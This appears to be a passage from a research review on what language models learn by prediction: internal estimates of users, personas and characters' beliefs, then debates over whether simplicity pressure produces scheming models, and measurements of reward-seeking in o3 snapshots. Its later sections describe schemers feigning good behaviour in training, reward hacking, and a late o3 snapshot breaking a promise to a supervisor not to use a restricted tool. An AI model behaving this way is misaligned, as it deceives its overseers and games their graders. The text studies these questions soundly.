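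*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) later examined how a network uses a rating once it has one. It tested a chess transformer at a series of ratings on positions where the transformer's preferred move was always a fork, an attack on two pieces at once. At each of the 18 increases in rating, the layers that contributed most to the choice were deeper on average.

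### Estimates of the user

A chatbot's user is also an author, since the chatbot continues a conversation that the user partly wrote. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in Llama 2 Chat, an open model with 13 billion weights. They had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users, and trained probes on the chatbot's activity. The probes identified the four traits with 94% to 98% accuracy.

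Chen and colleagues took the probes' higher accuracy in deeper layers as a sign that they were not just picking up the raw text. *How High Is 0.6?* checked this by training classifiers on sequences of words and characters from the same conversations. These classifiers were 92% to 98% accurate, and no probe was clearly better. The imaginary users had been written to reveal their traits, so the probes' accuracy can neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

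The steering results are stronger. For each trait, Chen and colleagues set the chatbot's internal estimate to opposite values and compared its answers to 30 questions. GPT-4 matched the answers to the values correctly 93% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers set the estimate to low socioeconomic status, the chatbot said that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, though it had earlier suggested some. The directions in the network's activity that were best for reading a trait worked less well for changing the answers, succeeding 80% to 93% of the time. The network therefore doesn't necessarily rely most on the directions that a probe reads most easily.

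Researchers have since found similar estimates in newer models. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports that probes identified users' demographic groups from their introductions with 100% accuracy. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) covers 13 traits in three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and finds that a compressed summary of the network's activity reveals these traits almost as well as the full activity.

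### Personas in pretrained models

Traits such as honesty or rudeness may persist across everything a person writes. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) calls a set of such traits a persona, and points out that inferring a speaker's persona can make their text easier to predict. One popular hypothesis is that pretraining therefore teaches a language model to simulate many personas. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the persona selection model, in which later training shifts the language model towards one of these personas, the helpful assistant.

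If so, personas should be present before a model becomes a chatbot. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 17 snapshots of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights. They had each snapshot continue texts that described a character called Alex as either evil or harmless. The difference between the average activity in the two cases gave a persona vector for evil. They made similar vectors for flattery, rudeness and humour.

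Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed even earlier, because the method only works on a model that can already write coherent text. Adding these early vectors to the finished chatbot still made its answers more evil, flattering or rude. Humour developed much later and was still weak at the end of pretraining. Results were similar in Apertus, a model trained on different data.

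The early vectors only roughly matched the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Vectors pointing in the same direction score 1, and unrelated vectors in so large a space would score close to 0. The vectors also came from stories about Alex, so they may represent how a character behaves rather than what the author is like.

Models can adopt some personas that no author ever had. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps the internal activity of three chatbots as they play 275 roles, including non-human ones. A network could build such roles from descriptions of characters, without estimating who wrote the descriptions.

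### What characters believe

Characters' beliefs are easier to study than authors' beliefs, because the researcher decides what each character knows. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories such as one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions.

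The team gave Mistral-7B, an open chat model, each story with a statement about what the pitcher contains. They then trained probes on the model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads could not predict whether Noor believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers could, with over 80% accuracy. Counting words would not be enough to tell whether Noor believed the statement, because that depends on combining what it says with whether Noor saw the swap.

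Next, they pushed the activity of the best heads in the direction that meant "the character believes this, but it is false". The table shows how often the model then chose the right answer about a character's belief.

| Model and change | Character sees the swap | Character misses the swap | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no change | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
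| Mistral-7B, belief direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, no change | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, random direction | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-7B, belief direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Unlike a random direction, the belief direction clearly affects the answers. But only Mistral got better at telling the two versions apart. DeepSeek chose the false-belief answer more often, whether or not it was right.

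In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out how a larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, finds its answer. In one story, Bob fills a container with beer and then Carla fills another with coffee. When asked what Carla believes her container holds, the model answers "coffee". The researchers also gave the model a second story, in which Carla comes first and her drink is tea. They then took the model's activity from just before its answer to the second story and copied it into the same point in the first.

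When the researchers copied the activity from after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 tests, so by then the activity contained the name of the drink. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. There, the activity contained only a pointer to the first drink mentioned, and the model followed that pointer back into the original text. If a story says that one character can watch another, the model uses a further lookup of this kind to give the watcher access to what the other character knows.

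This is a general procedure that works for any names and drinks, unlike the many local rules in OthelloGPT. But it isn't specific to beliefs, since the same pointers could keep track of who owns which container. In the main set of stories, characters also either know what a container holds or have no idea, so nobody has a false belief. The team did find the mechanism in the stories Zhu and colleagues used, where characters can be mistaken.

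### Theory-of-mind tests

Psychologists often test children's theory of mind, their ability to work out what others believe or want, with stories like Noor's, in which a character misses an important event. The table gives the results Zhu and colleagues report for older commercial models on such stories. A model had to answer correctly both when the character saw the event and when the character missed it, so guessing would score 25%.

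| Model | Belief, from what the character saw | Action, from what the character saw | Belief, from the character's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 17% | 18% |
| Claude 2 | 68% | 34% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 79% | 40% |

GPT-4 could nearly always infer what a character believed from what the character had seen, but it had much more trouble inferring the belief from the character's actions. A model with a single general account of how people think should be able to do both. In 2023, Tomer Ullman found that small changes to the classic tests misled GPT-3.5. For example, the model said that a person looking at a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" would expect it to contain chocolate.

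Newer models make far fewer mistakes. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, made only one partial mistake on a set of psychological tests. Models trained to reason step by step generally beat comparable models without that training, especially on the benchmark that penalized inconsistent answers most. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, also reports that leading models match people on many tests, but that simple changes of format can still cause mistakes. Even when models correctly state what someone believes, they don't always act accordingly.

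These improvements are weaker evidence for step 4 than they might seem, because the argument concerns what a network learns by predicting text. Reasoning models have had further training and can write out intermediate steps before they answer. Most of the experiments on characters and users have the same problem because they used chat models. The chess, sentiment and OLMo-3 results show more directly what a network can learn from prediction alone.

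### Hidden causes without people

Networks also infer hidden causes unrelated to people. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move between states that an observer can't see and produce one token at each step.

One simple example repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point starts with equal belief in the three possible positions. If the first digit is a 1, it may be the fixed 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the observer should now give a probability of 2/3 to a random digit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. In general, after a token x the observer's belief in each state j becomes

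new belief in j ∝ Σᵢ (old belief in i) × P(produce x and move to j | i)

An ideal predictor has to distinguish some beliefs even when they give the same forecast for the next token. After 0, 1, the next digit is certain to be the random one. After 1, 0, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both histories make 0 and 1 equally likely next, but they lead to different forecasts for later digits.

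Shai and colleagues tested a process with three hidden states, for which the ideal beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear map from the transformer's activity reproduced the fractal, including on sequences not used to fit the map. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the fractal disappeared. In a second process, the distances between the network's internal states matched the distances between ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-token forecasts. The network had therefore kept distinctions that don't affect the next token but do affect later ones.

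Similar evidence comes from a real language model. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that after Llama 3.2 reads about 100 numbers drawn from a distribution, its activity represents an estimate of that distribution, and that the estimate changes when the distribution does.

These results support the idea that a good predictor infers the state of its source. An author's identity could be another hidden state, as Shai and colleagues suggest for users. But their processes had at most five states and three tokens, and for human text nobody can calculate the ideal beliefs to compare with the network's. They also cite a hand-built transformer that solves the second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so good prediction doesn't require the linear representation they found.

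Their second process also shows that predicting a source can require more internal states than running it. Five hidden states are enough to generate the data, but an ideal predictor has to distinguish 36 states of belief. A predictor can still be short, because a short program could calculate all 36 from the five. But because of the extra states, a network organised for prediction need not look like a compact copy of its source.

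### Does knowing about people save bits?

The experiments on sentiment, skill, users, personas and characters measured what the models wrote or answered, but didn't report how much the loss rises when the information is removed. Shai and colleagues come closest to linking the information to the loss. They found that the belief geometry became more accurate as the loss fell during training, but training could improve both without one causing the other.

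A direct test would be to erase the skill direction from the chess network and measure the extra bits per character on new games. The test would also need to erase other directions that carry as much activity, to show how much of the increase came from general damage. If the network uses its skill estimate to predict moves, the extra bits should be concentrated on moves where strong and weak players choose differently. If the loss did not rise, the network might still hold a second copy of the skill estimate elsewhere.

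Other experiments show that information about a text's source can save bits when the model receives it directly. In *MAPLE* (2026), models given the place a text came from predicted the rest of it better than models without that information, and needed less training text to reach the same loss. That study covered places, not people. *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (2026) gave an 8-billion-weight model each author's earlier writing and improved its results on several tasks, though task results don't measure bits saved.

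*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) compares models trained on text from artificial grammars, with and without labels describing each text's hidden source. When the labels were later missing and the prompt was short, the models trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden properties. We would expect this if networks learn to infer a source because it improves their predictions, since the labels made much of that inference unnecessary during training.

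### Is compression the reason?

There is good evidence that language models represent some traits and beliefs of people, especially where changing the representation changes the output as expected. The claim that they do so because of compression is separate and can mean two things. Inferring an author may shorten the encoded text, which is the same as predicting it better. Or training may favour an author model because it keeps the total description, including the weights, short. The grammar experiment somewhat supports the first explanation but gives no evidence for or against the second.

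In the invented encyclopedia, identifying the author saves about 51,000 bits. An LSTM with 512 units has about a million weights in its recurrent connections alone, and storing them at 16 bits each takes about 17 million bits, far more than the saving. A better code for the weights might be far shorter, but there is no evidence that the network's total description was short, even though it learned to identify authors.

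Training on text without authors would help to separate the explanations, but the choice of text matters. The preprint *Source-Modeling as Compression* proposes training a network only on machine logs. Under almost any theory, such a network would probably contain no model of people, because the logs contain hardly any information about them, so the test would do little to separate the explanations.

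A better comparison would keep the same human sentences but shuffle them between documents, so that no document had a consistent author. The sentences would still describe people, but estimating the author's traits would no longer help to predict the next sentence. If the network still learned such estimates, better compression from tracking an author across a document could not be the reason. If it did not learn them, that would support that explanation.

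To test the second explanation, researchers would need networks that predict equally well but whose weights take different numbers of bits to describe, perhaps because some were trained with a penalty on description length. If training favours author models because they shorten the whole description, the networks whose weights take fewer bits should rely more on one shared model of authors and less on separate rules for each kind of text.

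## Does a preference for short descriptions favour models that pursue goals themselves?

A model can represent agents without acting as one. Karvonen's chess network apparently represented the player as a beginner and predicted weak moves, although it could produce stronger ones. A system with the goal of winning would have chosen the stronger moves. Step 4 of the compression argument is only that trained models represent agents, but some AI safety researchers use similar reasoning to argue that a preference for short descriptions will tend to produce models that pursue goals of their own, and perhaps hide them.

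A model that predicts people well may already contain much of what an agent needs. In the grid example, the shortest description of many walkers included a planner, and specifying a goal for it took less than 7 bits. A network with such a planner could in principle use it to pursue a goal of its own, with only a slightly longer description. But training on prediction doesn't favour this, because the loss falls only when the network better predicts the walkers' actual moves.

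### Search as a compressed policy

Evan Hubinger and colleagues set out the best-known version of the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They asked when training would produce a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for actions that score well on some objective. Some tasks require a very complicated policy (a rule that assigns an action to every situation), while training is generally biased towards simpler policies. A search procedure with an objective can be simple to describe and still produce a complicated policy. They call such a procedure "a highly-compressed version of whatever policy it ends up implementing".

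Suppose a robot has to reach a target that can be in any cell of a 10-by-10 grid. A table with the right move for every combination of position and target has 10,000 entries of 2 bits each, or 20,000 bits. A 1,000-bit planner that reads the target at the start of each trip produces the same moves. If it also reads the map, it can handle new walls, whereas the table would need new entries.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, went further, arguing that we can probably rule out a trained model made of many separate computations, each triggered by a particular situation, because explicit search with a simple objective is far more compact. OthelloGPT is evidence against this inference, since it seems to contain many narrow rules even though a much shorter program exists. But it learned to predict random legal moves, which requires no planning, so it is weak evidence about networks trained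 on tasks that require planning.

### The cost of running a search

Vendrov (2022) replies in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that search, meaning evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best, has a short description but takes a lot of computation. For example, one very short sorting program shuffles a list at random until the items happen to be in order. Ten items have about 3.6 million possible orders and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so the program can take extremely long to run, but Kolmogorov complexity counts only its length.

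Gradient descent trains networks that can do only a fixed amount of computation. Vendrov gives the example of a network that can perform at most 50 steps in a row, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Any computation the network uses to evaluate candidates is unavailable for a better direct policy. On the grid, a planner may have to examine most of the 100 cells before each move, while the table needs a single lookup. Vendrov therefore thinks trained networks may well be loose collections of rules of thumb.

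This objection applies to search but not to every kind of goal-directed behaviour. A thermostat compares the current temperature with the desired one and acts on the difference, without evaluating alternative actions. Vendrov allows that gradient descent might select for more elaborate systems of this kind. It might also favour search in tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as finding a way through randomly generated mazes. Vendrov considers human evolution a poor precedent because the genome's limited capacity favours compact designs, whereas networks have far more weights than they need.

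Wentworth answered that general-purpose heuristics make search much more efficient. In the comments on the post, a defender of this broader idea of search pointed out that people solve hard problems mainly by thinking about subproblems and analogies, and check few complete solutions. Vendrov would not call that search. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "search" means and partly about what strong performance requires. AlphaZero considers tens of thousands of positions before choosing a move, while Vendrov thinks AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, very likely does nothing similar.

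The limit of 50 steps also applies only to a single pass through the network. Reasoning models write at length before they answer, so they can try one approach, reject it and try another over thousands of passes. Search still takes computation, but a fixed number of layers no longer rules it out.

### Short descriptions or small norms?

In the same discussion, Vendrov argued that gradient descent finds functions with a small norm, a mathematical measure of a function's size or steepness, and that such functions need not have short descriptions. A commenter replied that gradient descent can favour short descriptions without measuring their length, because it starts from random weights and simple behaviours take up more of the space of possible weights.

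Vendrov's counterexample is a model consisting of a single N-by-N matrix. Each choice of entries gives a different function, so in general no description of the model's behaviour is shorter than the matrix itself. Some matrices do have shorter descriptions, but a randomly chosen one almost never does. When Vendrov asked for the short description of GPT-3, the commenter conceded that "short" might mean 500 gigabytes. That is larger than the network itself, whose 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

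The Boolean-function study found that simple functions fill more of the weight space in small networks, which supports the commenter. The LSTM experiments support Vendrov, because a penalty on squared weights favoured an approximate counter over a perfect one that had a shorter description. Neither result concerns networks that could either search or follow rules of thumb.

### From search to scheming

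A scheming model behaves well during training because it expects this to help it gain power later. In 2022 Hubinger used program length to argue that training might favour such models. His simplified analysis treats a model's length as a sum:

length of the world model + length of the search procedure + length of the goal

The models he compares differ only in their goals. A model that does what its developers want needs the goal they intended, which may be complicated. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all such goals give it a reason to perform well in training. Training could therefore settle on whichever of these goals has the shortest description.

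Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines what "simple" could mean in this argument. Hubinger measures simplicity by how long the network's algorithm would be if rewritten in a programming language such as Python. That length depends on the language, and Carlsmith is unsure when the difference can be ignored. He prefers to count the weights the network uses for the algorithm, because a solution that needs fewer weights leaves more for other purposes, which could lead training to favour it.

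He also warns against calling a hypothesis simple just because it is probable. In that sense, "the murderer is a man" is simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". "Training produces a schemer" would also be simple if most of the models that could do well in training were schemers, even if no schemer had a shorter algorithm than an honest model.

Carlsmith then estimates how many weights a simpler goal could save. Suppose a network with a trillion weights uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million weights, so leaving one out saves a millionth of the network. But a schemer still needs the concept, because it has to understand what its developers want in order to appear to comply. A simpler goal could therefore save only some of the weights needed to turn a concept the network already has into a goal.

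In Hubinger's account, a model's goal is a pointer to a concept in its world model. Carlsmith supposes that there are 2⁵⁰ concepts (about 10¹⁵), so an efficient code can identify one with 50 bits on average. If each bit takes one weight, a schemer with the shortest possible pointer uses about 50 fewer weights than a model with a pointer of average length, a saving of one part in 20 billion of the whole network.

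Whether 50 bits matter depends on how training favours simplicity. If training favours short solutions because they leave weights free, the saving is negligible. If training instead chose among solutions with probability proportional to 2^(−length), as in Solomonoff's mixture, a goal 50 bits shorter would be about 10¹⁵ times more likely. The number of suitable goals would also matter, since about a thousand equally long goals have the same total probability as one that is 10 bits shorter.

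There is little reason to expect such precision from gradient descent, which on the parity task missed a solution thousands of times shorter than the one it found. Even an ideal two-part code would accept a goal that was 50 bits longer if that goal saved more than 50 bits over all the training data, so a tiny difference in performance would outweigh the difference in length.

Carlsmith gives several further reasons for doubt. A schemer has to work out when to cooperate and when to defect, and this reasoning may take more weights than its simple goal saves. A bias towards simplicity is useful in a world model because real patterns are often simple, but this explanation doesn't carry over to goals, since there is usually no true goal for a network to discover. If training selected the simplest long-term goal whatever the task, we should expect results that Carlsmith finds implausible, such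 as a model trained to collect gold coins that secretly aims to maximise hydrogen. If concepts prominent in training are easier to turn into goals, that would also favour the intended goal and reward itself, which are among the most prominent.

A strong pressure towards simpler goals would also undermine a common motive for scheming. A model may behave well in training to protect its current goal from change. If training keeps simplifying the goal anyway, good behaviour won't protect it. Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals, other things being equal, but that the advantage may be very small.

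The argument is even weaker for pretraining, the stage the compression argument is about. Hubinger and his co-authors suggest that minimising next-token prediction error is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. If so, a schemer's description would not be clearly shorter than that of a model that only aims to predict well.

### Counting possible schemers

A related argument is based on the number of possible goals rather than the length of any particular model. Far more goals would lead a model to scheme than to behave as intended, the argument goes, so most models that do well in training are schemers. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't generalise. In the Boolean-function study, nearly all the functions that fit the training data do badly on new inputs,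 yet trained networks did well when the target was simple.

Hubinger and others answered that one should instead count weight settings or programs, which gives simple functions a much larger share than complicated ones. This explains why networks can generalise, but it also means that a large number of possible goals proves little by itself. The argument would need an estimate of how much of the weight space schemers occupy, and nobody has one. Neither the number of goals nor the length of their descriptions would be enough to calculate it, since singular learning theory suggests that volume in weight space also reflects robustness to errors.

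### When the objective is reward

After pretraining, developers usually train language models further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The objective is now the expected score rather than the code length of human text. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes an account in which selection increases or decreases the influence that computations inside the model have on its actions.

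One such computation is reasoning about the grader, or reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward-hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. A simple game-playing program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is reward-hacking, but it has no concept of a grader. A language model is reward-seeking if it decides against faking its test results because a grader would probably notice, even though it behaves as intended.

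Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a model that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy of a model on about 9,200 artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos. Half described a grader that prefers one style of code, and half described users or company leaders who prefer the opposite style. Another copy received documents with the preferences reversed. Their measure is

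(rate of the style when the grader prefers it and the others don't) − (rate when the others prefer it and the grader doesn't)

A positive difference means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The two preferences must conflict because, if the documents had mentioned only the grader, the model might have adopted the grader's style by inferring that users wanted the same thing.

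To check the measure, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party each time. They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later snapshots favoured the grader more, on average across 14 coding tests. The differences changed comparatively little when the documents set users against company leaders or a fictional European law, so the shift towards the grader was not simply a growing tendency to follow whatever the documents described.

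The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot broke the promise about as often before it saw any of the documents as it did in the first column, so that high rate is its ordinary behaviour. The striking result is how honest it became when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early snapshot, both sets of documents reduced the rate well below its starting level, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty.

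These results show that o3's beliefs about the grader influence its behaviour, which goes beyond representing a grader. They don't show that o3 had a long-term plan or was scheming. The measure doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several nearby motivations are at least as plausible as caring about reward itself.

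It is also unclear how general the trend is. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports that training gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack raised its average difference in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 points, but that the difference rose far less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned to hack less thoroughly. Meinke, a co-author, wrote in December that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tested OLMo-3 with the same method before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. OLMo-3 may have had too little reinforcement learning for the effect to develop, or the effect may depend on details of the tasks and graders.

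### Is this compression again?

A general strategy may gain influence in reinforcement learning because it can learn from many tasks at once. *Physics of RL* explores this with a simple mathematical model that divides attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. In the model, each approach improves with practice, and either could eventually earn a perfect score. Improvement on one task partly carries over to similar tasks.

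On a single task, reward-seeking can win out over a task-specific approach if it learns much faster, or if it starts with an advantage and the task-specific approach does not catch up too quickly. With more tasks, the improvements that carry over from one task to another add up. If reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as task-specific skills, more varied training makes it more likely to dominate. A model that rarely reasons about reward at the start needs more varied training before this happens. The post warns that several of its assumptions are unrealistic, including that skill at a task does not help the reward-seeking approach.

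Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The team reports that the framework held up in experiments on different models and training set-ups. Such measurements could test the idea that varied training tasks favour general strategies. Variety might have this effect even if the total amount of training stays the same. If a million attempts are split evenly across ten tasks, each task-specific skill gets 100,000 attempts. With a thousand tasks, each skill gets 1,000, but a strategy that applies to every task can still be trained on all million.

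This resembles the case for including a planner in the description of many walkers, where describing the planner once shortens the total because so many walkers share it. But the planner takes bits to describe, while a skill in reinforcement learning takes practice to acquire. A strategy could take many bits to describe and still spread because it is learned quickly and carries over well. The equations in *Physics of RL* have no term for a strategy's length or the capacity it uses, and one commenter suggested adding such a term.

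Some forms of reinforcement learning do include a penalty measurable in bits, the KL divergence between the trained model's behaviour and the starting model's. If the starting model reasons about graders in one attempt in 1,000, a trained model that does so every time incurs a penalty of at least 10 bits per attempt. The penalty depends on how unusual the behaviour was for the starting model, so two networks with the same behaviour get the same penalty, even if one has a far longer internal description.

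The pressure towards reward-seeking is therefore mainly a different mechanism from the one in the compression argument, although both favour solutions that apply to many cases. This pressure also favours other abilities that carry over between tasks, such as arithmetic and working out what the user wants. Reward-seeking has a clear advantage over working out what the user wants only where the grader's scores depart from what the user or developer intended.

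One could separate the two mechanisms by varying how often a model reasons about reward at the start of reinforcement learning, while keeping the architecture and tasks the same. The shortest description of a successful policy would not change, so a training process that always found it would produce the same policy at every starting rate. *Physics of RL* predicts that the starting rate can determine which strategy becomes dominant, and proposes experiments on small models in which researchers would set that rate.
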